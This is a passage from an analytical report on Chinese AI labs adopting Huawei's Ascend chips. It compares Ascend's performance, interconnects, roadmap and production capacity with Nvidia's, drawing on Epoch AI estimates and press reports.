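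The wait was short even though the average prompt had 98,440 tokens, because 97.2 per cent of the input was already in a cache, a store of results from earlier requests. This often happens when a user continues a long conversation. The chips processed only about 2,760 new tokens for an average prompt. The cache also explains why DeepSeek gives two speeds for reading prompts, 26,030 tokens a second per chip excluding cached text and 929,600 including it. A service whose users send long, unrelated documents would get speeds closer to the lower figure.

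DeepSeek calculates that each chip would bring in about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour in revenue at off-peak prices if there were enough customers to keep it fully loaded. The company gave no figure for the cost of the chip, electricity or staff.

Other companies can now reuse DeepSeek's work. According to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, developers for years tuned inference software for CUDA and left Ascend users to adapt it themselves, which was slow and difficult. A lab with a similar model can start from DeepInfer, although it would still have to write kernels for any parts of its model that DeepSeek's models lack.

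Before the November rule, Shan and Patel forecast that DeepSeek would rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, or even 2027. They think DeepSeek gets computing power it cannot buy elsewhere, and in return Huawei gets a leading lab to improve its software.

### Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai has used Ascend for both inference and training. In February 2026 it reported that GLM-5 could run on seven makers' chips: Huawei Ascend, Moore Threads, Hygon, Cambricon, Kunlunxin, MetaX and Enflame. It wrote fused kernels for the Ascend version and adapted vLLM and SGLang. A month earlier it had announced GLM-Image, an image generator trained from start to finish on Ascend servers with MindSpore, which is far smaller than the company's flagship language models. Z.ai also runs part of a data centre on Chinese chips, but that does not show which chips it used for GLM-5.4 or plans to use for GLM-5.5.

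The public evidence, including DePue's analysis of Kimi K3, suggests that Moonshot uses Nvidia chips. Its plan to approach Chinese chipmakers, which became public only in late November, also suggests that it had not secured much Chinese computing power for training by then. Because Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, a cloud company can run them on Ascend without Moonshot's help. That would make Kimi available on Chinese chips but would not help Moonshot train Kimi K4.

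Of the three labs in the AFP report, Z.ai has trained a smaller model on Ascend chips, DeepSeek uses the chips for large-scale inference, and Moonshot has shown little use of them. None has publicly shown that it pre-trained a flagship language model on Ascend.

### Running one model on several makers' chips

A lab that moves from CUDA to CANN comes to depend on Huawei instead of Nvidia. FlagOS, open-source system software from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is meant to avoid such dependence. Developers write their models using a common set of operations, and FlagOS supplies compilers and communication software for each chip. Chi and Xu report that it supports 35 chips from 21 makers and that developers can adapt a new model to 12 of them within a day.

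A model that runs within a day may still run slowly, because a portable kernel can leave much of a particular chip's power unused until engineers tune it by hand. China Telecom gained speed by designing its model around the strengths of one chip rather than writing code that works on all of them. FlagOS is therefore most useful for inference on moderately busy services, or for testing several makers' chips before choosing one. In a flagship training run, even a 10 per cent loss of speed could add millions of chip-hours.

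Portable software also makes it less certain that Huawei will gain the customers Nvidia loses. Z.ai has worked on seven platforms, so it can buy from another maker if Ascend chips are late or expensive. Huawei's plug-in for vLLM has a similar effect, because other chipmakers can use the same mechanism. But Guo wants any large model in the world to run efficiently on Huawei's chips, so Huawei has a reason to support open tools even if they also help its Chinese rivals.

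### How much began before November 2026

Almost all the public evidence of the move to Ascend comes from work that began before the November rule. By December 2025, China Telecom had trained models of between 105 billion and more than a trillion parameters on Ascend. Z.ai's work on GLM-Image and GLM-5 followed within two months, and the post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed in June. According to Zhidongxi, China Telecom published its technical report on the 285-billion-parameter model the day after access to foreign computing power tightened, so the training cannot have been a response to the tightening.

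DeepInfer came out two weeks after the rule, but DeepSeek had released the underlying Ascend libraries in September and was already serving users with the software. A person close to DeepSeek told 凤凰网科技 that working with Ascend and other Chinese chipmakers had been one of the company's priorities for the year (*DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉*, 2026). MiniMax had also nearly finished pre-training M4, which it adapted for Chinese chips, by early October.

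Moonshot's approach to Chinese chipmakers is the clearest new step since the rule, but it is still only a plan. No lab could have ported its training code and pre-trained a flagship model in the three weeks since the rule, so its effect on training will not be visible before 2027. For inference, the rule can at most speed up a move that DeepSeek and Z.ai had already made.

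## How far Ascend is behind Nvidia

Huawei's best current chip for training performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. But its memory is slightly faster than the H100's, and Huawei links far more chips into one machine than Nvidia does. If both companies keep to their published plans, Ascend chips will still be about four years behind in arithmetic speed in 2030.

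### Single chips

The table below compares three Ascend chips with Nvidia's Hopper (H100 and H200), Blackwell (B200 and Blackwell Ultra) and Rubin chips. Nvidia planned to start shipping Rubin in the second half of 2026. The figures for the Ascend 950 series come from *Ascend 910*, a reference page that draws on Huawei's technical documents. Those for the older 910C come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. Nvidia's figures are its own ratings, except for Rubin's power, which is an outside estimate.

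| Chip | 16-bit peak (trillion operations a second) | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB a second) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 800 | – | – | 128 | 3.2 | – |
| Ascend 950PR | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 128 | 1.6 | under 600 (slower version) |
| Ascend 950DT | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 | 4.0 | – |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
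| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 192 | 8.0 | 1,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 | about 1,800–2,300 |

All speeds are for floating-point numbers. A dash in a speed column means the chip does not directly support that format. *Ascend 910* gives a power rating only for the Atlas 350, a card with a slower version of the 950PR.

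The 950PR and the 950DT have the same processor but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for recommendation systems and prefill, the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT is for training and decode, when the model generates its answer. The 950PR went on sale in March 2026, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter.

In 16-bit calculations, both new chips are slower than the 910C they succeed. According to the research group Epoch AI, this is because Huawei shrank each of the two pieces of silicon that do the calculations from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Many of the 910C's pieces reportedly came from TSMC, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC. Larger pieces are more likely to contain a defect, so smaller ones probably give SMIC more usable chips. Developers can recover the lost speed by training in 8-bit floating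 point, which the 910C does not support, but only if the model and its training code tolerate the lower precision.

The ranking changes again when the chips are compared on memory speed. Running a 70-gigabyte model for one user, the 950DT could produce at most 57 tokens a second, compared with 23 for the 950PR, 48 for the H100, 69 for the H200 and 114 for either Blackwell chip. *China's Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market* (Uko, 2026) cites Huawei's claim that the 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of the H20, which Nvidia slowed down for China. That is plausible for processing prompts, but the H20's memory is two and a half times as fast as the 950PR's, so the H20 should generate answers faster.

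Price also narrows the gap. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. The 950DT has no authoritative price, however, and if the real price were $30,000, the B300 would be ahead on both.

### Linking chips into one machine

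Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has said that Chinese chipmaking will lag for a long time. Xu told Yicai Global that China could overcome this only with large linked systems such as Huawei's SuperPoDs (*Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026*, 2026).

Each chip in a SuperPoD can use data held by the others, so software can treat the group almost as one computer. Nvidia's equivalent is a rack of 72 chips joined by copper cables. Copper is fast and reliable, but *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) says it can connect two cabinets at most. Huawei therefore uses optical fibre between cabinets. Its Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, also known as CloudMatrix 384, has 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks. The system can perform 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 1.7 times as many as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra rack, but it uses more than five times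 as many chips.

Huawei had deployed over 1,000 SuperPoDs with 910C chips by September 2026, up from about 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The SuperPoD approach therefore works commercially at this size.

The next system, the Atlas 950, is much more ambitious. In September 2025, Huawei planned for it to have up to 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, covering 1,000 square metres. Xu said it would have 56.8 times as many chips as Nvidia's upcoming Rubin rack and 6.7 times as much computing power. At the time, Nvidia counted each Rubin package as two chips, but it now counts it as one. By the current count, the Atlas 950 has 114 times as many chips as the rack, so Huawei's figures imply that one Rubin package has as much computing power as about 17 Ascend 950s.

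Seven Rubin racks would therefore match the full Atlas 950 in peak arithmetic. Nvidia's customers can connect racks too, but over a slower network. In a Blackwell Ultra system, each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack, but only 100 to chips outside it. Huawei's advantage is that thousands of chips share the faster kind of connection, so a lab can spread a mixture-of-experts model more widely and give each chip fewer experts to run. Huawei says 96 per cent of the messages this creates are two bytes long, so the delay in sending each message matters more than the link's capacity.

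But some connections inside a large SuperPoD are slower than others. Huawei puts 64 chips in a rack, combines 16 racks into a group of 1,024, and joins eight groups through another layer of switches. A 950 chip can send about a terabyte a second into this network, but messages to distant chips pass through several shared links that may be congested. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send at full speed at once. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published how fast data can cross from one half of its system to the other, which a buyer would need to judge how well it handles heavy traffic.

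The largest version of the Atlas 950 had also not appeared in public by the summer of 2026. In July, Huawei showed one with 1,024 chips, an eighth of the planned maximum, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

### Electricity and failures

The Atlas 350 card performs 425 trillion 16-bit operations a second and uses just under 600 watts. An H100 does about twice as much arithmetic per watt, and a B200 about three times as much. If a 950DT used 600 watts, the 8,192 chips in a full Atlas 950 would need 4.9 megawatts, before cooling and networking. About 1,900 B200s would match its peak 8-bit speed and use 1.9 megawatts. The extra three megawatts would cost about $2 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is small next to the $164 million the Ascend chips would cost at Epoch AI's assumed price. Electricity therefore makes Ascend more expensive to run, but not by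 enough to rule it out.

Optical connections also use power. In conventional designs, plug-in modules at the edge of the server convert electrical signals into light. In its next system, the Atlas 960, Huawei moved this conversion to within a few centimetres of the processor to reduce power use and delay, according to Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026). Wallstreetcn reported that in a system of 4,096 chips, 5,500 of the new optical components replace 48,000 plug-in modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts per chip, more than a fifth of what an Atlas 350 card uses.

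The modules also fail. Even if each lasted 200 years on average, a system with 48,000 of them would have a failure about every day and a half. Huawei's 2025 design switches traffic to another optical path within about 100 nanoseconds of a fault, to avoid interrupting running programs. Huawei says the Atlas 960 will run twice as long without a failure as it would with conventional modules, and will be available 99.8 per cent of the time, which would mean about three minutes of downtime a day, compared with 13 for China Telecom's cluster after engineers repaired it. But Huawei has not started selling the Atlas 960, and China Telecom's cluster was far less reliable when it was new.

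### Peak performance and real training

No lab gets a chip's peak performance in training, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data, exchanging results or doing work that the peak figure does not count. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak performance that goes into the model's own calculations. The training-time estimates earlier in this report assumed an MFU of 40 per cent for the H100.

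Huawei's figures suggest that Ascend can be well below that. At Huawei's annual conference in September 2026, an executive said that its newer connections raise MFU in a cluster of 100,000 chips from 20 to 35 per cent, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, reports a larger improvement, of 2.75 times, from a simulation by a Huawei laboratory. According to the same speech, communication takes over 40 per cent of training time in conventional clusters of this size. If the share were exactly 40 per cent, removing all communication time would make training 1.67 times as fast. A gain of 2.75 times from this source alone would require a share of 64 per cent. The increase from 20 to 35 per cent is therefore easier to believe, although it also assumes that almost no waiting remains.

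China Telecom's cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910C chips shows how much utilisation matters. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 800 trillion operations a second and an H100 has 989 trillion, so one 910C equals 0.81 H100s. Epoch AI uses the same conversion for the 910C. The whole cluster is then worth about 6,600 H100-equivalents. If the H100s reach 40 per cent utilisation and the Ascend chips reach less, the cluster is worth proportionally less:

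| Utilisation of the Ascend chips | Cluster's value in H100s running at 40% | Time to train the 30-billion-weight model described earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 6,600 | 12 days |
| 35% | about 5,800 | 14 days |
| 20% | about 3,300 | 24 days |

The true figure is probably above the bottom row, because Huawei's figure of 20 per cent utilisation was for a cluster 12 times as large, where communication is harder. The number format can matter just as much. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second in 8-bit floating point as in 16-bit, and the 910C does not support the 8-bit format. If a lab trained entirely in 8-bit on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the Ascend cluster would match only about 3,300 of those H100s, even if it also reached 40 per cent.

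Even the lowest of these values is more than four times the 758 H100s that an overseas data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a US licence. A large Ascend cluster would be a real improvement for a lab that can no longer rent more than that in one place, but a poor replacement for a large Nvidia contract. The 2,200 Blackwell Ultra chips that Moonshot might have rented in Indonesia together have 84 per cent of the China Telecom cluster's peak 16-bit performance. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would train a model 1.7 times as fast as the Ascend cluster would at 20 per cent.

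### Huawei's roadmap

Xu published a three-year plan for Ascend in September 2025, with a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. On 17 September 2026 another rotating chairman, Wang Tao, brought part of the plan forward. Huawei split the Ascend 960 into two chips and moved the training version three quarters earlier, while admitting that it could not meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The memory figures for the later chips come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, which predates the change.

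| Chip | Date in the 2025 plan | Date in the 2026 plan | 8-bit peak (trillion operations a second) | 4-bit peak | Memory and its speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 GB, 9.6 TB a second |
| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 2,000 in the 2025 plan | 4,000, now perhaps 8,000 | not given separately |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 288 GB, 14.4 TB a second |
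| 980 | none | 2029 | double the 970 | double the 970 | not announced |

The higher 4-bit figure for the 960PR comes from two reports. In *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, Shilov (2026) reported that the chip's 4-bit performance was double what Huawei had led people to expect. In *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, Shilov (2026) described systems of 15,488 chips that together perform 120 quintillion operations a second, or about 7,700 trillion per chip.

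A lab that wants thousands of linked 960s for a training run may get them hardly any sooner, despite the chip's earlier date. Wang said the 960DT would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, but the Atlas 960 system goes on sale only in the third quarter with air cooling and in the fourth with liquid cooling. The 2025 plan had also scheduled the Atlas 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027.

The Atlas 960 may also be smaller than Huawei first promised. In 2025, Huawei planned for it to have up to 15,488 chips and perform 30 quintillion 8-bit operations a second. The version Wang presented has 4,096 chips and performs 8 quintillion, according to *2026华为全联接大会* (杨, 2026). That is about the same computing speed as Huawei planned for the 8,192-chip Atlas 950. Shilov still mentions 15,488 chips, so Huawei may be keeping the larger design as a separate product. Customers can also join several systems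 into a cluster of up to a million chips, over slower connections.

Huawei is certainly releasing chips faster than it did a few years ago, but to narrow the gap it has to improve faster than Nvidia. The Associated Press nevertheless presented the announcement as a sign that the gap between China and the United States is narrowing (ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026).

### Estimates for 2030

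Epoch AI, which has made the most detailed forecast, expects Ascend chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. On 24 September, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarised the research behind this forecast and put the lag at around four years, both for the performance of each chip and for the total computing power the two companies produce. In late November, *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei on Trump* (Stan, 2026) also described Huawei as far behind, but it used Epoch AI's figures, so it does not independently confirm the forecast.

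The forecast depends mainly on Epoch AI's assumption that US controls will keep SMIC from making anything denser than a 5-nanometre-class chip this decade. Epoch AI assumes this because Chinese versions of the most advanced lithography machines will probably arrive only after 2030. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin. SMIC's next process should be only about 20 per cent denser. Huawei therefore has to get most of its planned improvement from larger chips or from putting more pieces of silicon in each package, and both raise the risk of defects.

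The forecast also assumes that Huawei keeps to its roadmap. On that assumption, the two companies' 4-bit figures can be set side by side. The values for the 980 and the 990, which Epoch AI expects in 2030, assume that Huawei continues to double performance each year:

| Ascend chip | Due | 4-bit peak (trillion operations a second) | Closest Nvidia chip | Nvidia chip's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
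| 970 | late 2028 | 8,000 | B200 (9,000) | late 2024 | 4 years |
| 980 | 2029 | 16,000 | Blackwell Ultra (15,000) | 2025 | 4 years |
| 990 | 2030 | 32,000 | Rubin (35,000) | late 2026 | about 4 years |

Huawei could therefore almost match Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip today, in 2030, which would leave it about four years behind. Nvidia plans to release Rubin's successor, Feynman, in 2028 and might be shipping the generation after that by 2030. If Feynman only doubled Rubin's speed, it would do 70,000 trillion operations a second, more than twice as many as an Ascend chip released in 2030.

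In its full report, Epoch AI also predicts that Nvidia's lead per chip will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, the ratio of Rubin's 35,000 trillion operations per second to the 950's 2,000. Under Huawei's new schedule, the 960DT should be ready early that year, which would cut the ratio to about 9. If the 960PR reaches 8,000, Nvidia's lead in 4-bit arithmetic would be a little over 4 times by the autumn. The 960PR would also arrive less than three years after the B200, so the lag by this measure would be shorter than Epoch AI's estimate.

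After taking the new roadmap into account, Somala and Bye still expected a lag of around four years. They wrote that Huawei was aiming for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, compared with fourfold in the full report, and that much of the gain would come from designing the chips for shorter number formats. Shorter formats help most in inference, and the roadmap looks less impressive for 8-bit training. The 960DT should reach the H100's 8-bit speed in early 2027, more than four years after the H100 came out.

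Huawei has a better chance of competing on memory speed. The Ascend 960's planned 9.6 terabytes a second would exceed Blackwell's 8, little more than two years after the B200 appeared. The two chips could then perform similarly for a service that mostly writes long answers, if Huawei can get memory that fast from Chinese suppliers. Even the Ascend 970 would fall short of Rubin's 22 terabytes a second.

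Huawei's most optimistic prediction, reported in May by Pan, Baptista and Hall (2026), was that it would match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) put TSMC about five years ahead of Huawei and SMIC at the time. Huawei intends to catch up with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. TSMC aims to mass-produce true 1.4-nanometre chips from 2028, according to Quartz (2026), although Epoch AI expects them in 2029. Huawei would therefore still be two or three years behind, and its stacked chips would probably use more power.

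Huawei has some evidence that LogicFolding works. It says its first folded smartphone chip has 54 per cent more transistors in a given area and can either use 41 per cent less power or reach a 13 per cent higher top speed. Large AI chips are much harder to stack. Epoch AI calculates that a process yielding 70 per cent good chips at the size of a phone processor would yield only 12 per cent at 800 square millimetres. If Huawei paired chips that large without testing them first, fewer than 2 per cent of the pairs would have two good layers. Testing before stacking would avoid much of this waste, but the bonding can also fail, and heat is far harder to remove from an AI chip than from a phone chip. Ascend will not use LogicFolding until 2030, while Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser layers in Feynman in 2028.

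Software could widen or narrow the real gap. Nvidia's more mature software now gets more out of each chip, so Epoch AI thinks Ascend is further behind in use than on paper. Epoch AI's earlier article, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, said that China was closing the gap on paper and named software and manufacturing as the two remaining obstacles. If more Chinese labs train on Ascend, their engineers will find faults that Huawei can fix, and the company will learn earlier what new models need. Raising utilisation from 20 to 35 per cent would give a training run as much extra computing power as buying 75 per cent more chips.

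## How many AI chips China can make

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI, with less than 4 per cent of the combined computing power of the chips Nvidia produces that year. Chinese companies want to buy many more Ascend chips than Huawei can make. Production is limited mainly by the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and the capacity of SMIC's advanced production lines, and US export controls restrict both.

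### From wafer to finished chip

Making an AI chip takes three kinds of factory. A foundry prints circuits onto a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across, which is cut into dozens of rectangular pieces called dies. A memory maker stacks thin layers of memory into HBM. A packaging company then mounts the dies and the memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. An Ascend 950DT contains two dies for calculation and four stacks of HBM, so Huawei cannot finish one if either is missing.

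### SMIC's advanced lines

The most advanced foundries print their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older machines whose light has a much longer wavelength, so it has to print the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time, which raises costs, and even slight misalignments between passes can cause defects.

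Yield is the share of dies that work. In August the investment bank Goldman Sachs assumed a yield of 23 per cent on SMIC's advanced processes in 2026, rising to 50 per cent in 2030 and 75 per cent in 2035, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek为什么要16000张卡？* (2026). TSMC, which began mass-producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, now achieves more than 90 per cent.

Larger dies have lower yields. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit of area. In an example from Epoch AI, a 137-square-millimetre phone chip has a yield of 70 per cent, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, 35 per cent of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 18 per cent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies. A wafer has room for about 143 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger ones,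 so at two dies each it would supply enough working dies for 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. The 950 is slower, but in this example a wafer of 950 dies would provide more than twice as much 16-bit computing power as a wafer of 910C dies.

SMIC's capacity to process advanced wafers is uncertain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave a conservative estimate of 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Goldman Sachs seems much more pessimistic. It calculates that China could meet only 8 per cent of its demand for advanced wafers in 2025, and expects this to rise to 66 per cent in 2035, with a supply of 410,000 wafers a month against demand for 619,000.

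The Goldman and SemiAnalysis estimates may be closer than they look, because Goldman may be counting only the usable part of each wafer. Goldman expects supply to grow by an average of 46 per cent a year. Working back from its 2035 forecast at that rate gives about 13,600 wafers a month in 2026. At a yield of 23 per cent, SemiAnalysis' 60,000 wafers would produce as many working chips as 13,800 wafers without defects. The match could be a coincidence, since supply will not grow at the same rate every year.

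SMIC's factories are nearly full. Benjamin Ho of the bank Maybank told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was operating at 98 per cent of capacity. The company reported 93.7 per cent for the second quarter (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*) and 97.3 per cent for the third (付 and 王, 2026, *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*).

But SMIC's reported figures cover the whole company, which mostly makes older chips. Its total capacity is equal in area to about 496,000 12-inch wafers a month, so 60,000 advanced wafers would be roughly an eighth of it. The advanced lines could be well below 98 per cent without changing the average much. AI also increases demand for the older lines, because servers need controllers, specialty memory and power-management chips. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reported that SMIC's co-chief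 executive, Zhao Haijun, said orders for these chips had grown faster than expected in the third quarter. SMIC says it does not make GPUs or other main AI chips, but Epoch AI and other analysts identify it as the foundry for Ascend.

Competition among SMIC's customers is better evidence that its advanced lines are short of capacity. In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called this capacity a more immediate constraint on China than the country's ability to design chips. Zhao has said that SMIC gives priority to customers it already has commitments with, so a newcomer cannot get ahead of them just by offering more money.

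Huawei may need few of these wafers for its Ascend 950s. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million of the chips, which contain 2.14 million working dies. At a yield of 23 per cent, a wafer provides about 33 working dies, so SMIC would have to process 65,000 wafers, or 5,400 a month. That is less than a tenth of the monthly capacity of 60,000 that SemiAnalysis expected. But Huawei also needs wafers for its phone processors, and SMIC makes the 950 on its newest process, which may account for only a small part of that capacity. Even so, the calculation fits Epoch AI's view that memory limits Huawei more than SMIC does.

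### Memory and packaging

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is growing very quickly, but mostly in ordinary memory. Its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times as much as a year earlier, because of new capacity and high prices during a shortage (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Epoch AI cites estimates that CXMT will use less than 9 per cent of its memory wafers for HBM in 2026. High prices for ordinary memory make it expensive for the company to shift more production to HBM.

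HBM is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If a factory adds each layer successfully 95 per cent of the time, 66 per cent of eight-layer stacks will work, but only 54 per cent of 12-layer stacks. Epoch AI thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks, so it assumes the 950DTs Huawei ships in 2026 will have 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 144.

Until now, Huawei has relied mainly on foreign HBM. Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks before the US ban of December 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million. The older Ascend 910B needs four stacks and the 910C needs eight. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 used up 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million stacks, which Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up in 2026,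 would be enough for another 280,000 910Cs.

Huawei also had a stock of foreign dies. In 2024 it bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through a shell company, according to Epoch AI. Engineers who took apart a 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Huawei's earlier output was therefore higher than it could have been with Chinese parts alone.

Packaging has been less of a problem. Chinese companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. AI chips are harder to package, though, and each failure can waste good dies and scarce HBM. Failures will become more expensive as Huawei puts more silicon into each package.

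### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source and how many chips that memory can supply. It then converts the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit speed with the H100's. For the 910C it compares 16-bit speeds instead. Applying this method to rounded chip speeds gives the last column below:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
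|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 350,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and its smaller Chinese rival XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

The total is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's total is about 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as powerful.

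Huawei's share reaches only 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Epoch AI's most speculative input is smuggled HBM, which it infers from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory. But smuggling in 2026 accounts for only 80,000 chips, so an error there would hardly change the total.

The speed of CXMT's expansion matters more. Epoch AI treats forecasts of CXMT's HBM capacity as year-end levels and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. These two assumptions cut its estimate of how many chips Huawei could make with Chinese HBM from 960,000 to 240,000. Without them, Huawei's share would be about 5.4 per cent.

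Epoch AI took its figure for the 950PR from a press report of Huawei's plans instead. The estimated total of 1.5 million chips also matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to The Wall Street Journal. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, according to IDC figures in AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), so it would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. If it only repeated its first-half total, its computing power would be closer to 3 per cent of Nvidia's.

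In 2025, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Its plans have since changed. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs and expects much of the growth in its chip production to come from the 950PR, which lets Huawei keep increasing output while HBM is scarce.

Epoch AI also estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would remain around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, when it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents. The estimate excludes chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, so Huawei could produce more if it kept making them. Measured by memory speed, Huawei's output would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028. In Epoch AI's much more optimistic scenario for 2030, China has 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei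 would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, still less than Nvidia will probably ship this year.

### Waiting times

Ascend chips were scarce well before the November rule. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the chip had sold out by late August. In November, Ho said buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

The size of DeepSeek's order is unclear. 虎嗅网 gives 16,000 chips in its headline but at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in the article. techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* also discusses a cluster of 16,000. The smaller number is easier to believe, because 160,000 would be half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. An order for 16,000 would be only 5 per cent of them. If DeepSeek had to wait more than a year for that many, it would suggest that Huawei had promised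 most of its early production to other customers.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that Huawei might start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Even if deliveries begin then, they could take a year to complete. Liang has also said that DeepSeek would pay a large premium for Huawei's chips and that production capacity is the only obstacle.

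The shortage also limits Huawei's exports. Eric Xu has said that Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home and will send only small quantities to a few countries for testing, according to 香港新聞網's *華為國內份額超英偉達* (2026).

### Who sells the most AI chips in China

Xu also said that Ascend's share of the Chinese market had overtaken Nvidia's. That claim is about sales in China, whereas Epoch AI's 4 per cent compares Huawei's output with all the computing power Nvidia ships worldwide. If Nvidia's shipments to China continued at their first-half rate, they would come to about 1.36 million chips in 2026, less than a quarter of its total. Huawei could therefore outsell Nvidia in China with 1.5 million Ascends and still produce less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia ships worldwide.

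Xu's claim is still hard to verify. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) notes that it rests on Huawei's own data and that Nvidia's share in China is difficult to measure. IDC still had Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year:

| Supplier | AI chips shipped in China, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon together | about 393,000 | 20% |
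| Others | about 365,000 | 18% |

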